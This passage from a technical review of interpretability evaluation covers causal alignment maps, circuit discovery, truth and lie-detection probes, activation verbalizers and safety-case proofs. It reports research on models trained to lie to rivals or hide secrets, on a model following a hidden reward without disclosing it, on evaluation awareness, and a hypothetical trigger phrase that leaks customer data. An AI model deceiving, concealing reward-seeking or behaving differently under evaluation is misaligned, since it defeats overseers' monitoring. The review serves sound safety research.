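They then checked whether the model depends on these neurons. Removing all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy more on prompts that fit its pattern than on other prompts. Accuracy on matching prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The drop wasn't larger partly because the model uses several types of neuron for each prompt. In a second test, they predicted the relevant neurons from the numbers in each prompt. Removing these neurons did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons of other types.

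This account allows for errors that the textbook algorithm rules out. Suppose, as an invented example, that one neuron supports answers from 150 to 180, another supports answers ending in 8, and a third supports answers from 140 to 160. Only 158, the correct answer, gets support from all three. If the third neuron doesn't respond to this prompt, 158, 168 and 178 are tied, and the model may well answer 168, which is off by exactly ten. The textbook algorithm can't produce this error because it always carries correctly.

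Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain the failures. But those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support than on the prompts the model got right. This is modest evidence, because the difference is small and concerns when the model fails, not which wrong number it gives. The researchers also identified the neurons using only prompts that the model got right, so they may have missed some that cause errors. Still, someone with this account could look inside the model for signs of an approaching mistake, which the textbook account would give them no reason to do.

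### When the alignment does the work

If researchers can't find the carry with a rotation, they could try a more flexible alignment. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions and with no limit on flexibility, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, whatever the network does inside.

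- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Since the activation still identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can calculate the algorithm's variables from it and store them in separate coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map can convert the mixed coordinates into an activation that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires, so the map has done the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

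The fifth assumption is needed because alignment maps are invertible. Replacing an input's features with its own therefore changes nothing, and the network gives its usual answer. If that answer is wrong, no alignment map can make it match the algorithm's.

Sutter and colleagues' experiments went beyond the theorem, to networks that can't do the task. They tested Pythia language models on indirect object identification (IOI), choosing the name that occurs once. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for untrained models with random weights. These models had learned nothing about names, so the map must have produced the answers. Comparing the models' ordinary answers with the algorithm's would have exposed the problem, because an untrained model fails on ordinary prompts. Checking whether a model and an algorithm give the same outputs, including the same errors,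 therefore catches different mistakes from checking whether they agree under intervention.

Testing a map on new data is one useful check, because the theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that training will find one that generalises. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the map failed, though their maps did generalise to new prompts when the names were familiar.

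Another defence is to restrict the maps. Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, and argue that the choice of class should depend on what the explanation is for. Linear maps are the usual choice. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do have such variables. In the Pythia experiments, the score with linear maps roughly followed the model's ability as training progressed, but it sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps had learned some of the task.

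### Steering with an unused signal

Restricting the maps to linear ones turned out to be insufficient. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) describes how a linear map can combine two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that controls the output, into a variable that the network never uses.

Their thought experiment concerns a model that chooses between "is" and "are" after a singular subject. Its activation has two coordinates. The first records the subject's gender and affects nothing, while the second controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values "are". "The man" produces (−2, −1) and "the woman" produces (2, −1), so both correctly lead to "is". A researcher then replaces the component of "the man" along the diagonal (1, 1) with that of "the woman". The activations differ by (4, 0), which has the component (2,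 2) along the diagonal. Adding this to the activation for "the man" gives (0, 1), and the model outputs "are". The researcher could wrongly conclude that the model makes verbs plural after feminine subjects.

Sutter and colleagues produced this effect in Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. They then used the same kind of map to find the carry in Llama-3.1 8B, where rotations alone had failed. Swapping the variable they found changed the tens digit as the textbook algorithm predicts.

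When they removed both dimensions from the model, however, its accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. So although the feature could control the answer, the model hardly needed it to add. This is strong evidence rather than proof, because language models can compensate for missing parts. The researchers could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, which are unrelated to carrying.

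Moving activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recording the answers gave further evidence. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, each prompt started inside the region for its own verb form. Prompts with and without a carry were clearly separated, but along a direction perpendicular to the one that changed the answer.

This continues an older dispute. Makelov and colleagues had argued that DAS can create "interpretability illusions" by activating pathways that are normally dormant. Their test removes the part of a direction that has no effect on the next layer and measures how much of the intervention's effect remains. Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that good explanations can fail this test. In Makelov's toy network, which copies its input, one unit plainly carries the signal. Yet when the input is 1 and the swapped-in value comes from an input of 5, the removal lowers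 the output from 5 to 1.8. They also noted that the alleged illusions in GPT-2 had interchange intervention accuracies of at most 4.2%, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

The carry feature is harder to dismiss, because interventions on it worked. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues propose training alignments so that the swapped activations resemble ones that occur naturally. This should help when a swap produces an activation the network never normally has. It may not remove every parasite feature, since a swap can also produce an activation that is normal for some other input.

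Grant and colleagues also separate two claims that papers often conflate. An intervention may show that a pathway does something without showing that it is the pathway the network uses.

### Several circuits for one task

Research on circuits has the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, by Chen and colleagues, reports two IOI circuits in GPT-2 that share only 4.1% of their connections. Chen and colleagues then found 20 good circuits, and the set of connections shared by all of them kept shrinking as the number grew. They also found a circuit with just three connections, and could still find another good circuit after excluding any one of them.

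Their table suggests that these circuits may not describe how the model normally works. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy was 46.2%, no better than guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. The 96 connections that the circuits share may be essential, or the second circuit may solve the task only when the rest of the network is switched off.

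Circuits also vary with the prompt. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement. The circuits fell into two groups by prompt wording, with almost no overlap between the groups. A circuit averaged over all the wordings could describe neither group well. Since a task can be worded in any number of ways, Wu, Tonin and Cevher doubt that researchers can find one complete circuit for it.

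The circuit found also depends heavily on the discovery method. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two methods to six tasks in five models, with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 (shared units divided by all units in either circuit), while the circuits that one method, EAP-IG, found for *different* tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits built from individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but prompts for the same task shared few of those neurons.

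Two circuits with low overlap can still run the same algorithm, since a network could hold two copies of it in different places. One set of components can also fit more than one algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes a related point about causal abstraction, that exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. If two circuits give the same answers, they compute the same function on the tested inputs. To show that they use the same algorithm, researchers have to match their intermediate variables under intervention. They also have to test the network in normal operation to show that it uses either circuit.

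### Networks with planted circuits

Researchers can test their methods on a network whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, a tool from 2023, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, so every step of the computation has a known location. InterpBench, a benchmark from 2024, contains transformers trained to carry out chosen circuits, which makes their weights more like those of ordinary networks than Tracr's are.

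Mueller and colleagues trained an InterpBench-style network to solve IOI with a known circuit. They scored each discovery method by the probability that it ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5. The table compares some of these scores with CMD scores for IOI in GPT-2. CMD measures how far the circuits' average preference for the correct name is from the model's.

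| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD in GPT-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| NAP | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact edge patching, which measures the effect of each connection instead of estimating it, comes closest to GPT-2's behaviour but does worse than random at finding the planted connections. EAP with mean ablation does well on the planted circuit but poorly on GPT-2. Some of this mismatch may come from differences between the two networks, or from the smaller number of examples Mueller and colleagues used for exact patching because it is slow. Even so, how well a method preserves behaviour is a poor guide to whether it finds the right connections.

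A good result on a planted circuit doesn't guarantee success on an ordinary network. The planted tasks are simple, and their designers decided in advance where each step would happen. Chen and colleagues object that only one mechanism counts as correct in these benchmarks, so a method would lose points if it found a second circuit that also works. An ordinary network may also rely on many partial rules, as Llama 3 does for arithmetic, and a method that recovers a tidy program from a planted circuit could fail on such a network.

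Planted circuits also usually solve their tasks correctly, so they are of little use for testing how well a method explains errors. Researchers could test this by planting a program with a deliberate mistake, such as one that adds two-digit numbers but never carries a one. A good method should report that the carry is missing, but one that searches for the textbook algorithm might report a carry that the program never performs.

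## Probes scored on true labels and on what the model represents

Researchers often check whether a network's activations contain a variable, such as the carry in a sum, before testing whether the network uses it. They do this with a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a statement is true. They train the probe on labelled examples and leave the network's weights unchanged.

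The usual score for a probe is its accuracy on labels that people supply. A high score shows that the probe can recover the correct label from the activations. It doesn't show that the network uses this information, or that its output would match the label.

### What a probe's accuracy measures

A probe may learn the task by itself. If the activations identify the word, a flexible probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun, whether or not the network represents it as one. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and training the same kind of probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these random labels, so success on this control task should come from the probe's capacity to memorise. The paper calls the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the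 control task "selectivity".

On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe identified the real part of speech 97.2% of the time and the randomly assigned one 71.2% of the time, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Accuracy on the real labels barely differs between the two probes, even though the second can learn meaningless labels nearly as well as real ones.

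Later papers criticised the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) pointed out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task, so the best strategy there is to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that selectivity ranked one method last although the paper's other tests ranked it first. It also questioned whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone.

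Researchers still use control tasks, but some now design them to test for a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a written chain of reasoning will produce the right answer when researchers patch it in. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main results had a higher AUROC than the control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 for guessing).

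Even a selective probe can find information that the network doesn't use. To test whether a network uses the information, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it from the representations of BERT, a language model from Google. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words, and compared this with the result of deleting the same number of random directions.

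| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

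Probes could recover phrase boundaries well from BERT's representations, but BERT predicted words slightly better after this information was removed. The KL divergence between its outputs before and after the removal was only 0.01, so the small change in accuracy wasn't hiding larger changes that cancelled out. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much removing the property affected BERT's word predictions.

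In these tests, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered the word-prediction score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, so the model may make some use of them. The removal procedure was also crude. It deleted 738 directions to erase grammatical dependency labels, and deleting the same number of random directions also ruined word prediction. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the tests with two newer methods meant to remove the property more precisely.

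### Truth, belief and assertion

Some researchers want probes that detect when a language model outputs a statement it represents as false, so that developers can monitor models for deception. Such a probe could target whether a statement is true, whether the model represents it as true, or whether the model's output affirms it. Any two of these can differ. For example, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, but a model could represent it as true, or represent it as false and still affirm it.

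| Case | Is it true? | Does the model represent it as true? | Does the model say it is true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed and honest | No | No | No |
| Lying | No | No | Yes |
| Sincerely mistaken | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistaken and lying | No | Yes | No |

A truth probe with perfect accuracy outputs "no" in every row, so it misreports what the model represents in the last two, including the case where the model is sincerely mistaken.

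The distinction matters for catching lies, which are mismatches between what the model represents and what it says. Suppose a model represents 900 of 1,000 statements correctly, lies about 20 of those, and is honest about everything else. A probe that perfectly predicts the true labels disagrees with the model's output on 120 statements, but 100 of these are honest mistakes. A probe that perfectly predicts what the model represents disagrees only on the 20 lies. Its accuracy on true labels is just 90%, however, so anyone choosing by accuracy would pick the first probe, which can't separate lies from mistakes.

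Researchers can look up whether a statement is true and read the model's output, but they can't observe what the model represents. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues note in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that no well-defined procedure exists for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows.

### Probes trained without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced, tries to avoid the problem by using no truth labels in training. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". If p(yes) and p(no) are the probe's outputs on the two texts, training minimises the sum over questions of

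[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term keeps the probe from assigning a probability of 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a model other than its knowledge would have this structure.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that, for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe makes both terms of the loss zero. For example, a probe could output p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when a question contains an even number of words, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms would then be zero for every question, even though the probe's outputs don't depend on the correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues proved only that such probes exist, not that training finds them, so they also ran experiments.

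In one experiment, researchers trained probes on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. CCS and two other unsupervised methods did well with ordinary prompts. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

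In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A third version didn't state her opinion of the text, but gave examples in which she answered correctly except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, although they differed from the other probes only in their random starting values.

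These probes may not have tracked Alice's opinion. In the second experiment, they may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. Either way, they didn't track the sentiment of the review. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove such distractions by grouping the activations into clusters before normalising them. This may deal with "Banana" and "Shed", but Farquhar and colleagues expect a harder problem to remain. A model that predicts text by many kinds of people probably represents many sets of beliefs, all as consistent as its own.

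Probes trained on true labels worked well in all their experiments. However, if the model's answers on the training data are also correct, they match the true labels, so the labels can't show which of the two a probe has learned to predict.

### Models that answer wrongly on cue

Researchers can separate what is true from what a model says by training the model to give wrong answers when a certain cue appears in the prompt. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contains "Bob". In one addition task, a sum counts as true under the "Bob" rule only if its first digit is one too high, as in 34 + 25 = 69.

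"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" trains probes on models finetuned to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and make systematic errors when it names Bob. The probes were trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's. In the training data, the correct answer and the model's output are nearly always the same, so a probe could learn either one. On Bob's prompts, probes in middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer, but those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers and one trained on correct answers. When probes were trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

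The experiment shows that probes can recover correct answers that the model doesn't give. It is less informative about mistakes the model makes under both names, because probes are scored against the correct answer in those cases too.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how misleading the ambiguity in training data can be. In its experiment, a prompt states a secret value of 0 or 1, and the model earns rewards for reporting it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After training, Gemma-2-9B gave rivals the wrong value every time. A truth probe trained on ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts, which looks as though the model had learned to hide the truth.

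But on ally prompts, the true value and the answer the model should give are the same label, so a probe trained only on those prompts is equally a probe for the prescribed answer. On rival prompts, its AUROC is 0.006 for the true value and 1 − 0.006 = 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Probes trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 for the true value from the same activations, which therefore still contained it. These probes had about twice as many examples, including labelled rival prompts, and may have been reading a copy of the value stated in the prompt. Even so, the first probe's score of 0.006 wasn't evidence that the model had lost or hidden the true value.

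Checking a probe on additional honest answers doesn't solve this. Jayabahu also had two probes for Llama-3.1-8B that scored perfectly on new ally prompts, but on the same rival prompts, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, offer better evidence of what a model represents. They trained models to use a fact but deny knowing it. One model writes replies that suit a female user but says it doesn't know the user's gender. These replies show that the model has the information, so researchers don't have to infer this from the truth of the fact. The most effective way to extract the secrets was to write the beginning of a reply and let the model continue, which doesn't require access to activations.

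### Labels for deception

A deception detector needs labelled examples of deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have suitable ones. They want examples of strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief to achieve something, and they identify three obstacles to getting them.

- A wrong answer may be a conditioned response. If researchers train a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. The same objection applies to the "Bob" models.
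- The model may be playing a role. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, it is a secret service agent who has to reassure the president after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and its steady voice, as if it were writing fiction.
- The prompt may change what the model represents as true. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. In the MASK scenarios, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always worked. A false statement about its identity might therefore be a lie in one case and an honest mistake in the other.

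Researchers could look for statements the model knows are false, rather than for deceptive intent. Smith and colleagues stress that a detector should flag statements that contradict the model's beliefs, not all false statements, because models are often mistaken. This still requires labels for what the model believes. Labels from written reasoning are clear when the model states an intention to deceive, but a detector tested only on those cases might miss deception that the model doesn't write down.

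von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, deal with role-play by choosing a reference point. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary helpful assistant, even if it fits the character the model is playing. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from 15 characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician.

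In this data, the instruction to play a character always comes with a false answer, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. The researchers therefore also made a version in which true and false answers follow the same instruction. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, especially on this version.

Three further tests reversed correlations that probes might be exploiting. In the first, the model was told to put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice was between "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The second made false answers more likely than true ones, and the third had the character privately believe something false. Every existing probe failed at least one test. A new linear probe, trained on simple facts that included answers conflicting with instructions, passed all three.

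Before testing, von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question the ordinary assistant got wrong. This ensures that the model can give the right answer, but it also removes all sincere mistakes. On the remaining questions, the labels for truth and for the assistant's belief are identical, so a perfect truth probe and a perfect belief probe would get the same score. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark shares this limitation because it drops the inputs its models get wrong.

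The discarded questions could help distinguish belief probes from truth probes. If the model gives the same wrong answer in all five samples, a belief probe should classify that answer as true and a truth probe should classify it as false. Scoring probes separately on these questions would be the counterpart of error agreement for circuits. It would still treat consistent answers as a sign of belief, which is reasonable only when the model has no incentive to lie.

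### Descriptions of activations in ordinary language

A probe predicts only the property that researchers trained it to predict. A newer approach passes the activations to a second language model, which describes them or answers questions about them. The second model could base its output on traces of the input text and its own general knowledge, so the output doesn't necessarily reveal what the first model was computing.

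Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on questions such as which currency a country uses. They compared two methods, Patchscopes and LIT, with a baseline in which the describing model received only the input text. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a describing model without further training, while LIT trains the describing model to answer questions about activations.

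| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Input text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 27% | 61% | 68% |

Neither method scored higher on average than the baseline. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and answers from the reconstructed text were about as accurate as LIT's on most tasks. High scores on these questions are therefore weak evidence of how the first model processes its input.

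For a stricter test, they trained the first model on biographies of invented people, which the describing model had never seen. When the people's attributes were also invented, both methods scored 0% on all six kinds of question. They then trained only the describing model on the biographies. A faithful description of the first model's activations should now contain none of these facts, but the methods gave "correct" answers 12% to 50% of the time. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these were probably lucky guesses.

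One response is to accept that the activations contain the input and to reconstruct it openly. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) first reconstructs the source text, then has a separate model answer questions from the reconstruction. This recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the text's general meaning than the best earlier method, and up to 9.3 points more of the details. Readers can inspect the reconstruction, which makes errors easier to trace, but anyone who already has the input learns little from it.

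*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that descriptions can beat reading the transcript only where the activations contain something the input doesn't, such as a secret that researchers have trained into the model. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used a test of this kind in *Activation Oracles*. They trained one model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and a second model, the oracle, had to name the word from the first model's activations.

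Such tests need a check for lucky guesses. In a similar experiment in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the word "book" appeared in 40% of one model family's descriptions when the secret was something else, so naming "book" correctly is weak evidence that a description reflects the activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) found no useful signal in the confidence that four oracles stated. For free-text answers, how often an oracle repeated an answer across 20 attempts was a much better guide.

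Natural language autoencoders use the activation itself as the target. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. If h is the activation, ĥ the rebuilt version and h̄ the average activation, the score is

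fraction of variance explained = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²).

The score rose from about 0.3 to 0.4 before joint training to 0.6 to 0.8 afterwards. It doesn't use correct answers, so it measures faithfulness to the model. However, a description can identify an activation without explaining it. If the two models agreed to number every activation, "number 417" would allow perfect reconstruction, but a reader would learn nothing from it. An earlier system by Chalnev picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

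The descriptions in the Anthropic study seem to carry information mostly through their ordinary meaning rather than through a code of this kind. Paraphrasing them, reordering them or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly. But they contain many false claims. For example, a description of an activation from a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentions. Such a claim can still help reconstruction because it is close to the real topic. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

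Readers can check a description's claims about the input against the text, but not its claims about what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations change when the model's beliefs should. The descriptions mentioned being under evaluation more often for test transcripts than for real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

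The researchers also tested whether the model uses the information in the descriptions. In one experiment, the user asks for an odd number but the system prompt rewards even ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. A similar edit to a planned rhyme worked only about half the time. These edits are better evidence than a plausible description, but like the steering experiments on the carry, they show only that a direction can change the answer. They don't establish that the model normally relies on it.

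## What different safety arguments require

Interpretability results can serve as evidence that a system is safe, but the standard they must meet depends on the argument they support. In many industries, engineers set out such an argument in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses the usual definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists seven families of evidence for AI systems, including mechanistic evidence about how a system works inside.

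The five arguments below are simplified, but each has a premise that interpretability could support.

### The system is accurate enough

1. The system is acceptable if it gives the intended answer on at least a proportion b of its inputs.
2. A proof from the network's weights shows that it does so for a stated distribution of inputs.
3. The inputs it will receive follow that distribution.

The conclusion concerns the task, because accuracy is P(M = h), but the proof must hold for the actual weights. The rule "output the largest number" is perfectly accurate at finding the largest number, whatever any particular network does. An explanation E can still help, since M must be right wherever E is right and M agrees with E. Hence

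P(M = h) ≥ P(E = h) + P(E = M) − 1.

If an explanation always gives the right answer and someone proves that the model agrees with it on at least 99% of inputs, then the model is at least 99% accurate. The explanation's accuracy alone implies nothing about the model.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes proofs of its performance shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. Their weights show that the attention head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies the number it attends to most.

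Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from a network's weights, and a mathematical argument that, for any network with this architecture, the number can't exceed that network's true accuracy. A mistaken explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. These proofs are among the 102 versions that Gross and colleagues tried.

| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed (average) | Computing operations (approximate) |
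|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2^47 |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2^25 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2^21 |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder bounds on sums | 34.9% | 2^21 |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16,777,216 possible sequences and uses no understanding of how it works. The cubic proof divides the network into separate paths and checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. It can skip a sequence with four different numbers because the network must be right on that sequence if it is right on all the simpler ones that use only its numbers and have the same largest and last number. This takes about four million times less computation. The sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, which lets them treat all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for them.

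Gross and colleagues call this treatment of the unexplained parts "pessimal ablation". A proof has to assume the most harmful value for these parts, rather than the average used in mean ablation. The cubic proof leaves 4.69% of sequences without a guarantee, although the networks fail on only 0.08%. Most of the sequences without a guarantee are therefore ones that the network gets right. The proof doesn't need to reproduce or explain any errors, because it only puts an upper limit on how many there are.

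Model faithfulness still affects how much accuracy a proof can guarantee. Some of the proofs simplify an attention matrix to a single important direction, and proofs of the same length guaranteed more accuracy in networks where this simplification was closer to the truth. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity.

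The main obstacle is that small errors add up. Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix in the attention calculation separately, and each error was small. But they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, so their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

Later work extended the method to other small networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof of how an MLP block helps a network add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. Earlier accounts had not explained that block.

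Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to derive them from a crosscoder, which reconstructs the activations of many layers from one set of features. If εₗ is the limit on the reconstruction error at layer l, then

εₗ = Kₗ × εₗ₋₁ + (new error at layer l),

where Kₗ is the most that layer l can magnify a difference in its input. Suppose every layer can double a difference and adds a new error of 0.1. After ten layers, the limit is 102.3. In the paper's experiments on a small story-writing model, the bounds were informative for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. (The paper also uses "fidelity" for loss recovered, which is a task score.)

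Even a proof that covered a large language model would need a formal definition of the right answer. Such a definition is easy to write when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody has one for an acceptable reply to any request.

### No mechanism produces harmful behaviour

1. The explanation describes what the network does on every input it may meet, including rare and unfamiliar ones.
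2. Nothing in the explanation produces harmful behaviour.
3. The parts of the network that the explanation leaves out can't produce it either.

This argument needs much more than good average agreement. Suppose a customer service model reveals another customer's data whenever a message contains a certain unusual phrase, which happens in 1 message in 10,000. Researchers test two circuits on a million messages, 100 of which contain the phrase.

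| | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages on which it matches the model (of 999,900) | 999,500 | 999,300 |
| Data leaks it reproduces (of 100) | 0 | 100 |
| Average agreement | 99.95% | 99.94% |

Circuit 1 scores higher and contains no sign of the leak. If it gives the proper reply to those 100 messages, it will also be more accurate. Someone who chose it for either score and then inspected it for harmful mechanisms would find none and wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

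Measuring with KL divergence gives nearly the same result. If the model leaks with probability 0.99 and the circuit with probability 0.01, the divergence on each of those messages is very large, at 4.5 nats. But those messages add only 0.00045 nats to the average over all messages.

Most test sets wouldn't contain the failure. With 1,000 random messages, there is a 90% chance that none includes the phrase, and it takes 29,956 messages to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The phrase may also be far more common in use than in testing, because anyone who learns it can use it every time. If half of all messages contained it, Circuit 1 would agree with the model on only about 50% of them.

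Researchers can score known failures separately, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. For unknown failures, they would have to limit what the omitted parts can do. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to do this for sparse autoencoders and transcoders.

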